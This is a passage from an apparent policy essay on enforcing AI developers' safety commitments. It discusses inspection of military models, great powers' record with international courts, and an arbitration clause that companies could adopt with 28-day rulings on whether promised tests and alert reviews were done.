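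Governments will be even less willing to let foreigners examine a model that their armed forces use. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI for this reason, but a developer can sell the same model to a bank and an army. A government could then call an embarrassing case a military matter. The best available answer is probably to follow the labour mechanism, under which a government may refuse an inspection but the panel takes the refusal into account.

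The strongest objection is that powerful countries may ignore a panel or refuse to create one. In the 1980s, the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice after the court decided it had jurisdiction. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling in 2016. Both countries have complied with many WTO rulings, but those mostly concerned trade rather than military power. Trager and colleagues add that the great powers had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe air travel, whereas their interests in AI partly conflict.

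A panel created by contract would not need their consent. The companies that signed the White House accord could add an arbitration clause, as the brands and unions did in Bangladesh. The companies would have to decide who could complain, and obvious choices would be large customers and organisations whose systems an AI agent had entered. The clause could bind each company only to its own published promises, to reduce the antitrust risk of competitors agreeing to hold back products. An adjudicator could then decide within 28 days whether a developer had run a promised test or reviewed its alerts on time. The clause would not cover Chinese developers unless they joined, and an American company could refuse to sign it. However, banks, insurers and government departments could make signing a condition of doing business with them.
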